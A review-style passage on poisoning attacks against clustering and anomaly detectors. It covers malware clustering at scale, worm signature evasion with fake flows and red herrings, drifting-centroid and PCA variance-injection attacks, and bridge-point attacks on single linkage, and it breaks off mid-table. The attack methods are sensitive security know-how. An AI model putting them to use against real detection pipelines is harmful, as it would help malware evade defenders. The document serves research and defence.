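# Poisoning of Unsupervised Clustering and the Supply-Chain Risk of Unlabelled Data

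## Clustering without labels and how outside data gets in

Clustering methods sort data points into groups by similarity, without labels that define the groups in advance. Marketers use them to segment customers, biologists to analyse gene data, and security companies to sort malicious software (malware) into families. Poisoning means adding or altering data before a system learns from it, so that the result changes to suit the attacker. Clustering is vulnerable to poisoning because anyone who supplies some of the data has some influence on which groups appear, and there are no correct labels to check those groups against.

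### From a stranger's upload to an analyst's decision

VirusTotal is a website that checks files for malware. Anyone can submit a file through a web page, a browser extension or a programming interface, and more than 70 antivirus scanners then examine it. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, the scanning companies receive the results and use them to improve their own systems, and paying customers may receive the files. One upload by a stranger can therefore end up in many companies' data.

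*A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) covers 328 million scan reports on 235 million files, collected from the service over a year from December 2020. By the end of 2021, about a million previously unseen files were arriving each day. An analyst may need hours or even days to examine one file, according to *ClarAVy* (2025), a paper on naming malware. Software therefore has to group the files before analysts examine them.

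The software compares files by their features, which are measurable properties of each file. Van Liebergen and colleagues took 27 features from the reports and their contents. One is a fingerprint of the list of system functions that a program imports; others cover its icon, the certificate that signs it and its overall structure. Whoever makes a file has a good deal of control over its features, even though an outsider cannot alter the software that extracts them.

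The grouping has to be fast. van Liebergen and colleagues tried three methods and allowed each 24 hours to group one day's files. Conventional hierarchical clustering, which compares every file with every other, failed on the lightest day, which had 620,000 files. The crudest method, which groups files that share the same value of one chosen feature, took under an hour on the heaviest day, which had 2.2 million. Using the structural fingerprint as the feature, it sorted the whole year's files into 33.2 million groups in about 15 hours, and 29.2 million of those groups held a single file.

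On two older collections with known families, the crude method produced groups that were 90 to 100 per cent pure, depending on the feature, but it split families across many groups. With the structural fingerprint, recall, which measures how far each family stays together, was only 13 to 21 per cent. Van Liebergen and colleagues accepted low recall in exchange for purity because an analyst can examine a few files in a pure group and apply the verdict to the rest. *Clustering Malware at Scale* (2025) also ranks purity, which it calls homogeneity, above other measures.

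The groups then get names, usually from the labels that antivirus scanners attach to files. Van Liebergen and colleagues used a tool that reconciles the scanners' labels and obtained a malware family for 64 per cent of their files. Outsiders can also influence this stage. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues showed in *Trust Under Siege* that an uploader can cause scanners to label harmless apps as members of a malware family.

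Once a group has a name, people act on all of it at once. Incident responders can apply the same remedy to every file in a family, which *AutoPYara* (2026) gives as a main reason for clustering malware. *Exploring the VirusTotal Dataset* (Milenkoski and Sánchez Martínez, 2024) describes how threat analysts use groups to tie files to particular attackers or campaigns. Van Liebergen and colleagues used their own groups to look for malware that every scanner had missed. They found 190,000 undetected files in some 29,000 groups where at least half of the files had four or more detections, and judged these undetected files likely to be malicious. In one group of 13,172 Android apps, only five had no detections. Judging a file by its group is reasonable if nobody has tampered with the group, but it would also lead analysts to judge a harmless file malicious if somebody had surrounded it with malicious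 lookalikes.

Tampering at the collection stage has already happened. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records a case in which researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Somebody had used a code-rewriting tool to turn one file into many variants, which had reached a virus-sharing platform within a short time. The variants shared a compile time, and their code was 74 to 98 per cent similar. Some would not run but still counted as members of the family. Web-scale collections of images and text can also be tampered with at this stage, because they draw on pages that strangers control.

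### Four algorithms on six points

A planted point is one that an attacker made and put into the collection. How much it can change the clusters depends on the algorithm. Six points on a line, at 0, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8, form two obvious groups, and four common methods all find them, each in a different way. The definitions here follow scikit-learn's *Clustering*, the documentation of a widely used software library.

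K-means needs the number of groups, k, in advance. It starts with k provisional centres, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until the centres stop moving. With k = 2 and poor starting centres at 0 and 1, the first round puts the point 0 in a group by itself and the other five in a group with a new centre at 4.8. In the second round, 1 and 2 switch to the left-hand group, and the centres settle at 1 and 7. The aim is to minimise the sum of squared distances from points to their centres, which here is 4. A bad start can leave the method stuck at a worse answer, so users often run it several times. *Malware Clustering in the Wild*, a survey by Raguvir S, Li and colleagues (2026), found that k-means was the most commonly used algorithm for malware clustering.

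Single linkage and complete linkage are both hierarchical: every point starts as its own group, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest groups. Single linkage measures the distance between two groups by their nearest members. Neighbours that are 1 apart join first, leaving two groups with a gap of 4 between them. Complete linkage measures by the farthest members. It builds the same two groups, in merges at distances 1 and 2, but by its measure the distance between them is 8. The user picks the distance at which merging stops. Any value between 1 and 4 yields the two groups under single linkage, and any value between 2 and 8 does so under complete linkage. Under single linkage, only the empty stretch of line between the groups keeps them separate, which is why early attackers placed bridge points there (planted points between two clusters that cause the algorithm to join them).

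DBSCAN groups points that lie in dense regions. The user sets a radius and a minimum number of neighbours, and any point with at least that many others within the radius is a core point. Core points within the radius of one another share a group, and other points join a group if they lie within the radius of one of its core points. Remaining points are noise and belong to no group. Take the points 0, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8, with a radius of 1 and a minimum of two neighbours, not counting the point itself. The core points are 1 and 7, so 0 and 2 join the group containing 1, and 6 and 8 join the group containing 7. A seventh point at 4 would be noise.

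An attacker who knows the clustering method knows what to disturb: a group's mean for k-means, the nearest pair of points between two groups for single linkage, the farthest such pair for complete linkage, or the number of neighbours a point has for DBSCAN.

### What missing labels take away

Poisoned data can also harm a classifier, which learns from labelled examples, but its owner can hold back some examples with trusted answers and count how many the classifier gets wrong. A clustering has no agreed right answer to check against. Biggio, Pillai and colleagues (2013) observed in *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* that clustering also has no separate test stage. The software directly groups the data people submit, so an attacker changes the result by supplying or altering that data. They also had to abandon the usual definition of a successful evasion, a malicious item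 that passes as legitimate, because unlabelled data generally has no malicious or legitimate class.

A changed result can then be mistaken for a discovery. Suppose new points appear at 20, 21 and 22. Both linkage methods and DBSCAN, with the settings above, report a third group, and so does k-means if the user raises k to 3. The group may be a new malware family or three files that one person made to form a group, and the distances are identical in both cases. Points outside every group can also be mistaken for a discovery. Raguvir S and colleagues note that files which density-based methods discard as noise may belong to entirely new families, and they cite an experiment in which one such method left up to 68 per cent of a malware collection outside any group.

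Operators of malware collections have labels for some of their files. In the VirusTotal data, scanner labels gave 62 per cent of new files a family when they were first seen, and an operator could compare those families with the clusters. Analysts most need clustering for the other 38 per cent, which had no family label to compare.

Mohus and Li (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning*, reviewed 86 papers and found poisoning attacks against most types of unsupervised learning, which works without labels. They found a noticeable lack of defences, and several defences that work for labelled data do not work without labels. In 2026, Raguvir S and colleagues still listed cluster poisoning as an open problem in malware analysis.

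An attacker may have any of four aims. The first is to merge groups, so that 0, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8 form a single cluster and two malware families look like one. The second is to split a group, say {0, 1, 2} into {0, 1} and {2}, so that an analyst who has dealt with one part does not think of the other. The third is to hide an item. A file at 12 would stand out, but the attacker can alter it so that it sits at 9 and joins 6, 7 and 8, while the other points stay where they were. *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms* (2019) traces this idea to Dutrisac and Skillicorn, who in 2008 described placing items at the edge of an existing group. The fourth is to create a group that corresponds to nothing real, as the points at 20, 21 and 22 might.

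Biggio and colleagues call hiding an "obfuscation attack" and use "poisoning" only for attacks that damage the grouping as a whole. In the broader sense, an attack with any of the four aims is poisoning.

### Measuring the damage

To score an attack, researchers compare the grouping it produces with a reference, either known labels or the same algorithm's grouping of clean data. The comparison depends only on which points are grouped together, not on the names of the groups. Suppose an attack leaves the six points as {0, 1}, {2, 6} and {7, 8}.

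The Rand index (RI) is the share of pairs on which the two groupings agree. Six points make 15 pairs. Two pairs are together in both groupings and eight are apart in both, so RI = 10/15 = 0.67. Random groupings also agree on many pairs, and the adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for this:

ARI = (RI − E) / (1 − E)

where E is the Rand index to expect from random groupings with the same group sizes. Here E = 0.56 and ARI = 0.24. A value of 1 means identical groupings and a value near 0 means no better than chance.

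Mutual information measures how much a point's group in one grouping reveals about its group in the other. Normalised mutual information (NMI) divides this by the average entropy of the two groupings, where entropy is the uncertainty about which group a randomly chosen point belongs to. NMI tends to rise with the number of groups even when the groupings match only by chance, so adjusted mutual information (AMI) subtracts the amount expected by chance. In the example, NMI is 0.52 and AMI is 0.30. The AMI value depends on the details of the formula. For the same grouping, scikit-learn prints an AMI of 0.225, which results from using the larger of the two entropies instead of their average.

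Clustering accuracy is the share of points that match when each group is paired with at most one reference group, with pairs chosen to match as many points as possible. Biggio and colleagues added two counts. Split is the largest number of final groups that any one original group is spread across, and Merge is the largest number of original groups that any one final group contains points from.

| Measure | {0, 1}, {2, 6}, {7, 8} | All six points in one group |
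|---|---|---|
| Rand index | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Adjusted Rand index | 0.24 | 0 |
| Normalised mutual information | 0.52 | 0 |
| Adjusted mutual information | 0.30 | 0 |
| Clustering accuracy | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Split | 2 | 1 |
| Merge | 2 | 2 |

A complete merge still has an accuracy of 0.50, so an accuracy figure means little without the number of groups. All of these scores are also poor at revealing a hidden item, because moving one file among thousands to a different cluster barely changes them.

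The larger difficulty is that operators mostly lack the reference labels that researchers have. The two labelled collections that van Liebergen and colleagues used were the largest public ones they could find. Together they held about 34,000 files, the newest from 2016, compared with 235 million in the feed.

An operator can compute an internal score, which needs no reference but measures only how compact the groups are and how far apart they lie. A common one, the silhouette, takes each point's mean distance a to the rest of its own group and mean distance b to the nearest other group, and computes (b − a) / max(a, b). The average over the two clean groups is 0.77. If an attacker adds three points at 100, 101 and 102, k-means with k = 2 puts them in one group and all six original points in the other. The ARI for the original points drops from 1 to 0, while the average silhouette over all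 nine points rises to 0.97.

Using the silhouette to choose the number of groups does not help either, because the correct three-way grouping scores only 0.84, lower than the merged one. The Davies–Bouldin index, another internal score, on which lower is better, is also better for the merged grouping (0.04) than for the correct one (0.15). A third score, the Calinski–Harabasz index, is better for three groups in this case, but an operator without labels cannot know which score to trust. The choice matters in practice because the malware-clustering method that Biggio and colleagues attacked set its number of groups by the lowest Davies–Bouldin index.

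## 2005 to 2012: poisoning detectors that learned from live traffic

In the early 2000s, worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine over a network) spread faster than analysts could study them. Firewalls recognised a worm by its signature, a pattern of bytes that its copies contain, and a person usually had to find that pattern by hand. Researchers hoped software could extract it from live traffic instead. *Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation* (Venkataraman, Blum and Song, 2008) begins its timeline of such systems in 2003 with Honeycomb, Earlybird and Autograph. Other researchers hoped to catch previously unseen attacks with anomaly detectors, which learn what normal traffic looks like and flag whatever departs from it. Both kinds of system could learn without human labels, but both learned from data that attackers could send.

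### Fake flows that split a worm family

Polygraph, which James Newsome, Brad Karp and Dawn Song published in 2005, was designed to detect polymorphic worms, which scramble their code in every copy. Most of a worm's bytes change, but a few usually have to stay the same for it to break into its target, and Polygraph looked for those. A filter first sorted connections, or flows, into a suspicious pool and an ordinary pool. One such filter was a honeynet, a set of decoy machines for which any incoming flow counts as suspicious. Because filters misclassify some flows, the suspicious pool also contained harmless ones, and Polygraph used hierarchical clustering to separate these from the worm.

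For each pair of groups, the software took the byte strings that all their flows shared and counted the ordinary flows that also contained them, which would be false alarms. It merged the pair with the fewest false alarms and stopped when every remaining merge would cause too many. Two copies of a worm share its fixed bytes, which are rare in ordinary traffic, so they should merge early. Polygraph's developers reported that the system still worked when 80 per cent of the suspicious pool was noise.

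Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, showed how a worm could keep its copies from being clustered together. Each copy sends a fake flow to the same machine as the real one, so the filter collects both. The fake lacks the fixed bytes that the worm needs but shares some random strings with that one copy. In the experiments these strings came to ten bytes, while the worm's distinctive fixed part was two. Ten matching bytes are rarer in ordinary traffic than two, so the software tends to pair each copy with its own fake before it pairs two copies. The pairs then have little in common except the standard wording of a web request, which would match ordinary traffic, so the software stops merging. Three copies and three fakes end up as three pairs, none of which yields the bytes that identify the worm.

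Polygraph also had a method without clustering, which scored each string by how much more common it was in the suspicious pool than in the ordinary one, and flagged a flow if its total score passed a threshold. The fakes misled this method by carrying overlapping fragments of strings from ordinary traffic, such as "Firefox/0.10.1", which appeared in 12.2 per cent of requests. An ordinary request with the full string then collected the score of every fragment. In a test with ten worm copies and ten fakes, a threshold of 9.5 caught every worm but also flagged 11.74 per cent of ordinary requests, and any higher threshold missed every worm.

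Polygraph's software was not public, so Perdisci and colleagues wrote their own version. They ran it on a simulated worm and about 100,000 ordinary web requests from an academic network. They counted an attack as successful if no clustering-based signature matched the worm and the scoring method flagged more than 1 per cent of ordinary traffic. They ran the test 45 times with one set of string fragments (set A) and 20 times with another (set B). The table gives the percentage of runs in which the attack succeeded.

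| Type of signature | A, one fake per copy | A, two fakes | B, one fake per copy | B, two fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared strings in any order (clustering) | 73.3 | 88.9 | 65 | 95 |
| Shared strings in a fixed order (clustering) | 60.0 | 73.3 | 40 | 90 |
| Scored strings | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| All three at once | 44.4 | 62.2 | 20 | 85 |

One fake per copy makes half of the pool noise. Perdisci and colleagues concluded that this could defeat Polygraph in most cases, but all three signature types failed together in only 44 and 20 per cent of runs. The attack reliably defeated the whole system only with two fakes per copy, which made two-thirds of the pool noise. Polygraph had earlier tolerated 80 per cent noise because that noise was accidental.

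Perdisci and colleagues also analysed Nemean, another signature generator, but did not test it. Nemean grouped connections partly by how often each byte value occurred. A fake made by shuffling a worm's bytes has the same frequencies, so it would probably join the worm's group. The mixed group would then have no useful pattern in common.

### Misleading samples with correct labels

The fakes succeeded because the filter misclassified harmless flows as worms. A slower but more accurate filter, which runs the targeted program and observes whether a flow really takes it over, would reject them. Newsome, Karp and Song, who had developed Polygraph, then showed in *Paragraph* (2006) that accurate filtering was not enough. They described attacks in which every flow in the suspicious pool is a real worm.

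Polygraph's simplest signature consists of every string that all the collected copies share. A worm can exploit this by carrying optional strings, or "red herrings", that it does not need. These enter the signature, and later copies that lack them get through. Suppose the worm has α optional strings and each copy includes each string with probability p. After the system has collected s copies, about α·p^s of the strings are common to all of them. A new copy contains all of those with probability p raised to that number, so the expected share of worms that the signature misses is

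F(s) = 1 − p^(α·p^s)

With 400 optional strings and p = 0.995, the signature still contains about 242 of the strings after 100 copies and misses 70 per cent of new worms. Newsome and colleagues built this attack into a real exploit, whose 800 bytes of padding had room for 400 two-byte strings. The miss rates they measured agreed with the formula.

A second version needs more coordination but does more damage. Every copy begins with all 400 strings, and the worm drops one each time the defenders publish a new signature. Each signature is therefore out of date as soon as it appears, until the system has collected 400 copies.

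Newsome and colleagues estimated the consequences with a model of a worm that scans internet addresses at random. The model assumed a million vulnerable machines, 1,000 monitored addresses, and instant delivery of new signatures to every machine. The worm infects about 0.1 per cent of the remaining vulnerable machines for every copy that the monitors collect. An ordinary polymorphic worm is detected after five copies, when it has infected 4,990 machines, or 0.5 per cent. With the dropped strings it infects 330,000, or 33 per cent, and with random strings at p = 0.999 it infects 305,000. Nobody released such a worm. The assumption of instant signatures favours the defenders, so a real delay would have made the dropped strings even more effective.

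Clustering does not help against red herrings. If all the worm copies land in one group, the signature is the same as without clustering, and if they land in several groups, each group's signature requires even more optional strings. Hamsa, a rival system, resists red herrings better because it stops adding strings once a signature causes few enough false alarms. It missed 5 per cent of new worms in the setting where Polygraph missed 70 per cent.

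The scoring method also withstood red herrings, but Newsome and colleagues found another way to defeat it. The worm includes some of the strings from a type of request that makes up, say, 5 per cent of ordinary traffic. Ordinary requests with the full set of strings then score higher than the worm, however many worms the system collects. Polygraph's developers had suggested taking the ordinary pool from an old recording, made before anyone knew what the worm would look like. But an attacker could send harmless requests containing chosen strings before that recording was made, and later write a worm that uses those strings.

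### Moving a detector's idea of normal

Anomaly detectors have a related weakness because they keep updating what they count as normal traffic. A simple one represents each item as a list of numbers and stores the mean of past items. It flags and discards any new item farther than r from the mean, and uses the rest to update the mean. Suppose r = 1 and an attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious item at distance 3 from the mean. The attacker can send harmless-looking items at distance 1 from the current mean, on the line towards the malicious item. The detector accepts each one, and the mean moves a little. Once the mean has moved by 2, the malicious item is at distance 1 and the detector accepts it.

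If the mean covers n past points, the first planted point is one of n + 1 and moves the mean by r/(n + 1). The attacker places the next point on the new boundary, which moves the mean by r/(n + 2), and so on. After m planted points, with no other traffic in between,

shift = r·(1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + m)) ≈ r·ln(1 + m/n)

Shifting the mean by d therefore takes about n·(e^(d/r) − 1) points. With n = 1,000 and r = 1, that is about 6,390 points for d = 2 and about 53,600 for d = 4. Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph showed in 2006 that the number of points required grows exponentially with d. This favours defenders, since every past point makes the mean harder to move.

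The same weight of past data also stops the detector from adapting when legitimate traffic changes. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, therefore studied detectors with a fixed memory of n points, which discard something old for each new point. In the simplest version, the detector subtracts the current mean instead of a particular old point. Each planted point then moves the mean by r/n, however many came before, and

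shift = r·m/n

A shift of 2 now takes 2,000 points and a shift of 4 takes 4,000. Discarding a random old point gives the same result on average. In simulations, the mean still drifted at a steady rate when the detector discarded the old point nearest to the new one, even though this keeps the memory varied. With many features, it drifted faster than in the simplest version.

Normal traffic slows the attacker down. Suppose that planted points make up a share ν of what arrives and the mean has already shifted by d. A planted point pushes it forward by r/n. A normal point pulls it back by d/n on average, because normal points are centred on the original mean. The two effects balance when ν·r = (1 − ν)·d, so the expected shift never exceeds

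d = r·ν/(1 − ν)

An attacker who controls a tenth of the traffic can move the mean by at most 0.11r on average, however long the attack runs. When the detector's memory is fixed, the attack's success therefore depends on the poisoned share of the traffic, and the absolute number of planted points affects only how long the attack takes.

The limit assumes that the detector keeps accepting normal items. As the mean moves away, some normal items fall outside the boundary and no longer pull the mean back. Kloft and Laskov added a safeguard that makes the detector stop learning, or return to an earlier safe state, if its false-alarm rate passes a set level. When that level is low, the limit on the shift hardly changes. The safeguard would also stop the attack in the example long before a shift of 2, because if all normal points lie within 1 of the old mean, a detector whose mean has moved by 2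 flags practically all of them.

Real attacks needed much smaller shifts. Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of web requests at a German research institute and compared them with 20 known exploits, representing each request by its three-byte sequences. The exploits lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the boundary. The table applies the formulas to those distances, with n = 1,000 and r = 1. The last column gives the share of traffic an attacker needs when the memory is fixed and normal traffic keeps arriving.

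| Shift needed | Planted points, unlimited memory | Planted points, fixed memory | Share of traffic needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.058 (nearest exploit) | 60 | 58 | 5.5% |
| 0.179 (farthest exploit) | 196 | 179 | 15.2% |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 | 67% |

For the real exploits, unlimited memory adds almost nothing to the attacker's effort, because the exponential curve is nearly straight at such short distances. The limit on the attacker's share of traffic matters more. In simulations with a fixed memory, the attack for the farthest exploit failed with a 14 per cent share and succeeded with 16 per cent. For the nearest exploit, it failed with 4.5 per cent and succeeded with 6 per cent. Kloft and Laskov thought that such shares could be too hard to reach on a highly visible site, but a few hundred requests might be enough on a quiet one.

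### Adding traffic to hide a flood

Benjamin Rubinstein, Nelson, Joseph and others attacked a detector that measured the volume of traffic on every link of a backbone network. It used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which the measurements varied most, treated the top few as normal, and raised an alarm when too much of a new measurement lay outside them. This should expose a denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic.

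Suppose a network has two links whose traffic varies independently, and PCA treats one direction as normal. Traffic on link A typically varies by 10 units around its average, and traffic on link B by 1. PCA therefore takes A's direction as normal, and a flood of 30 units on B falls entirely outside it. If an attacker makes B's traffic vary by 20 units during training, PCA takes B's direction as normal instead, and the same flood lies entirely along it. On a real network, adding less traffic tilts the normal directions partway towards the flood.

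Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, tested this on data from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 nodes. The simulated attacker controlled one node, added varying amounts of traffic along a single route for a week, and launched the flood the following week. When trained on clean data, the detector missed 4 per cent of floods. Adding an average of 4 per cent to the traffic on the route's links doubled that rate, and adding 10 per cent raised it to 24 per cent. Both increases come from a scheme that used knowledge of the traffic at the compromised node. A second scheme, which switched a fixed amount of extra traffic on and off at random, was less effective.

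A slower attack worked better. When the attacker raised the volume by only 5 per cent a week, a flood had a 50 per cent chance of escaping detection after three weeks, because each week's poisoned traffic became part of the detector's baseline for the next. Rubinstein and colleagues also increased the number of normal directions in the detector, but this did not protect it.

A year later, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) proposed a defence in *ANTIDOTE*, which replaced PCA with a version based on robust statistics. Ordinary PCA finds the directions of highest variance. Variance is calculated from squared deviations from the average, so a few large bursts of traffic can determine the result. Robust estimates limit the influence of extreme values. Under poisoning, the ordinary detector came close to random guessing, while the robust one performed much better. Robust methods also have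 limits, which depend on the share of the data that an attacker controls.

### From detectors to groupings

By 2012 it was clear that attackers could poison a learning system by sending it data, without breaking into it, but almost all the evidence concerned detectors. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov noted in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) that researchers had previously studied poisoning only for simple anomaly detection methods. Polygraph contained a clustering step, but Perdisci and colleagues judged their attack by whether the final signatures caught the worm and did not measure how much the clusters had changed.

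The drift results apply only partly to clustering. A k-means centre is also a mean, so planted points pull it in the same way. But moving one centre also moves the border with the neighbouring cluster, so genuine points can switch clusters and shift both centres further. The formulas for a single mean don't account for this effect. Single linkage has no mean to move, so attackers use bridge points instead.

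The safeguards are harder to transfer to clustering. Kloft and Laskov assumed that the detector had started from clean data, and they stopped its learning when it rejected too much normal traffic. An open malware collection may have no clean data to start from, and clustering without labels has no false-alarm rate to monitor. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues knew of only a few works on attacking clustering and none that proposed a specific countermeasure.

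Later work narrowed the gap slowly. The thesis *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* (2019) estimated how many points an attacker would need to plant against DBSCAN, but it too treated the algorithm as an anomaly detector. Cinà's *Vulnerability of Machine Learning* (2023) still found poisoning of unsupervised learning relatively little explored, and attributed this partly to how hard it is to devise attacks and defences.

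## 2008 to 2014: planting points that join or split clusters

Attacks on clusters themselves, rather than detectors built on them, came out of research on surveillance. James Dutrisac's 2007 master's thesis, *Counter-Surveillance in an Algorithmic World*, points out that people who resisted surveillance had ways to hinder data collection and the response to the data, but had neglected the analysis in between. Dutrisac devised attacks on three common types of analysis, including clustering.

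### Hiding at the edge of a group

Dutrisac and Skillicorn (2008), in *Hiding clusters in adversarial settings*, argued that the records of people with something to hide tend to form small "fringe clusters" at the edge of a normal cluster, because illicit activity makes the records unusual but the people try to appear normal. Dutrisac and Skillicorn found that many mainstream algorithms could not detect fringe clusters, and that adding a few carefully chosen records could subvert more sophisticated algorithms too.

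Adding three suspicious records at 9.5, 10 and 10.5 to the six points used earlier (0, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8) shows both effects. Under single linkage with a cut (the distance at which merging stops) of 1.2, the suspicious records form their own cluster, because the gap between 8 and 9.5 is 1.5. With a cut of 2.5, they join the cluster containing 6, 7 and 8. An attacker can also hide them in that cluster at the 1.2 cut by planting one record at 8.75, which is 0.75 from both 8 and 9.5.

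Skillicorn (2009) argued that analysts have to keep adapting because both normal behaviour and adversaries change. His summary of that article in *Recent Publications* warns that choosing whichever model fits the data best gives adversaries predictable ways to hide. His later notes, *Tips for Adversarial Analytics*, compare several methods. K-means and density-based algorithms tend to absorb nearby records into the larger group. A few planted records can make Expectation-Maximisation, which models data as a mixture of overlapping distributions, miss outlying records. Hierarchical clustering can do better because it produces a tree of merges, where a small hostile cluster may appear as a branch that joins late, but it is too slow for most large collections.

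### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

Biggio and colleagues credited Dutrisac and Skillicorn with the ideas of hiding items in fringe clusters and merging two clusters by placing points between them. In 2013 there was no systematic way to measure how much harm such attacks could do, so Biggio and colleagues adapted a method from research on classifiers. The evaluator specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, then looks for the best strategy available to that attacker.

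An attack may be targeted, affecting only certain items, or indiscriminate. An attack on integrity moves some items to a different cluster while leaving the rest of the grouping roughly as it was. An attack on availability makes the whole grouping useless, and an attack on privacy extracts information about the people in the data. In these terms, obfuscation is a targeted attack on integrity, and poisoning in the narrower sense is an indiscriminate attack on availability.

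An attacker's knowledge can include the data, the features, the algorithm and its settings. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows all of these. A more realistic attacker doesn't have the target's data but can gather a surrogate, a similar dataset from the same kind of source. For malware, the attacker could do this by running decoy machines like those defenders use.

The attacker can add only a limited number of points and cannot change anyone else's. In the poisoning tests, the added points had to lie within a fixed range, such as the range of the genuine data. In the obfuscation tests, the attacker started with existing items and could move each one only a limited distance, since malware has to keep working after its author alters it.

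The evaluator also needs a measure of damage. Biggio and colleagues write a grouping as a table Y, with a row for each point and a column for each cluster. An entry is 1 if the point belongs to the cluster and 0 if it does not. Multiplying Y by its transpose Yᵀ (the same table with rows and columns swapped) gives a table of pairs, with a 1 wherever two points share a cluster. If Y is the clean grouping and Y′ is the poisoned grouping of the same genuine points, the damage is

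d = ‖YYᵀ − Y′Y′ᵀ‖

The double bars mean squaring every entry, adding up the squares and taking the square root. The planted points do not count towards d.

When every point belongs to exactly one cluster, d is the square root of twice the number of pairs that changed, because the table lists each pair in both orders. Biggio and colleagues describe d as the number of changed pairs, but the difference doesn't affect which attack ranks highest.

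### One point between two groups

With a cut of 2.5, single linkage separates {0, 1, 2} from {6, 7, 8}, because the gap between them is 4. A point planted at 4 is 2 away from each group, so the algorithm joins 2 to 4 and 4 to 6, and all seven points end up in one cluster. Nine pairs of genuine points that were in different clusters now share one, so d = √18, or about 4.24.

How many bridge points an attacker needs depends on the gap g and the cut t. Evenly spaced, m points divide the gap into m + 1 steps, and the groups join if

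g/(m + 1) ≤ t

For a gap of 4, one point is enough at a cut of 2.5, but a cut of 1.5 requires two and a cut of 1 requires three. Group size does not matter, so one planted file would still join two groups of a million files each at a gap of 4 and a cut of 2.5. With the drifting mean that Kloft and Laskov studied, by contrast, the attacker had to supply a certain share of the traffic.

An attacker who is unsure of the cut has to weigh the possibilities. Biggio and colleagues express the best strategy in general form as

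maximise E[g(A′; θ)] over all A′ in Ω

Here g is a score for how well the attack meets its goal, rather than a gap as before. A′ is the set of planted points, Ω contains every set the attacker can make, and θ stands for the details of the target system. E averages the score over the attacker's beliefs about θ. Suppose the attacker considers cuts of 2.5 and 1.5 equally likely and uses d as the score. A single point at 4 works only if the cut is 2.5, so its expected damage is half of 4.24, or 2.12. Two points at 3.33 and 4.67 work in both cases, so their expected damage is 4.24. Biggio and colleagues tested only perfect-knowledge attackers, who have no uncertainty to average over.

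### Searching for the best place

The best place for a planted point is obvious with six points on a line, but not in larger datasets, because no formula predicts how hierarchical clustering will react to a new point. An attacker could try random changes and re-run the clustering after each one, but finding the best set of points this way would take a very large number of runs. Biggio and colleagues instead added one point at a time, choosing the best available position at each step. When they mapped the damage for every position in a small example, it peaked between clusters that were close to each other, so they searched only such positions.

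The candidate positions come from the single-linkage tree. To produce k clusters, single linkage leaves out the last k − 1 merges. Each of those merges would have linked the nearest members of two groups, so a point planted between those members could join the groups. The midpoint is the natural choice because it makes the longer of the two remaining gaps as short as possible. For the groups {0, 1, 2}, {6, 7, 8} and {20, 21, 22}, the missing links run from 2 to 6 and from 8 to 20, so the candidates are 4 and 14.

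Biggio and colleagues tried three ways to choose among the candidates. Bridge (Best) adds each candidate in turn, re-runs the clustering and keeps the most damaging one. This takes k − 1 runs for every planted point.

Bridge (Hard) avoids these runs by assuming that each candidate would merge its two clusters. Merging clusters of a and b points changes a·b pairs, so this method favours links between large clusters. It can choose a link too long for one point to bridge.

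Bridge (Soft) works like Bridge (Hard) but replaces the ones and zeros in the table with probabilities. With the estimates that Biggio and colleagues used, the probability that point x belongs to cluster c simplifies to

p(c | x) = S(c) / S(all)

where S adds up e^(−‖x − y‖²/h) over every point y in the cluster, or over every point in the dataset. Nearby points therefore count far more than distant ones. The number h controls how quickly the influence of a point fades with distance, and Biggio and colleagues set it to the average distance between points. For the six points, that average is 4.13, and the point at 2 belongs to the left-hand group with a probability of 98.9 per cent and to the right-hand group with 1.1 per cent.

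The probabilities help when a link needs more than one planted point. If the gap between two groups is 4 and the cut distance is 1.5, the first bridge point changes nothing, so Bridge (Best) scores it zero and selects a different point, even though adding a second bridge point would join the groups. Probabilities change gradually, so Bridge (Soft) can favour a link between two large clusters even when one point cannot join them.

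### Why joining clusters can break them up

In their experiments, Biggio and colleagues chose a new cut after each planted point, always picking the one that brought the result closest to the clean grouping. The measured damage is therefore the minimum that these planted points could cause under any choice of cut. A real operator could not choose cuts this way, because they would not know the clean grouping.

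For the six evenly spaced points, this advantage cancels the attack. With a cut of 1.5, the planted point at 4 forms a cluster by itself, and the genuine points return to their original groups.

Real clusters are less even. Suppose the right-hand group is at 6, 9 and 12, with members 3 apart. On clean data, any cut between 3 and 4 still gives the groups {0, 1, 2} and {6, 9, 12}. Once an attacker plants a point at 4, no cut gives those groups.

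| Cut | Groups of genuine points | Pairs changed | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | {0, 1, 2, 6, 9, 12} | 9 | 4.24 |
| From 2 to just under 3 | {0, 1, 2, 6}, {9}, {12} | 6 | 3.46 |
| From 1 to just under 2 | {0, 1, 2}, {6}, {9}, {12} | 3 | 2.45 |
| Below 1 | Six single points | 6 | 3.46 |

The least harmful cut is between 1 and 2. It has to be smaller than 2 to keep the two sides apart, but the members of the right-hand group are 3 apart, so it breaks that group into single points. The planted point was meant to join the two clusters but instead splits them into four, and it forms a fifth cluster by itself.

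### Toy data, malware and digits

Biggio and colleagues tested single linkage because security researchers used it widely. They compared the three bridge methods with two simpler ones, averaging each result over five runs. Random plants points anywhere within the range of the data, while Random (Best) tries k − 1 random positions for each point and keeps the most damaging one.

For each method, the table lists Split (how far an original cluster is scattered), then Merge (how many original clusters end up mixed together).

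| Method | Toy data, 20% planted | Malware, 5% planted | Digits, 1% planted |
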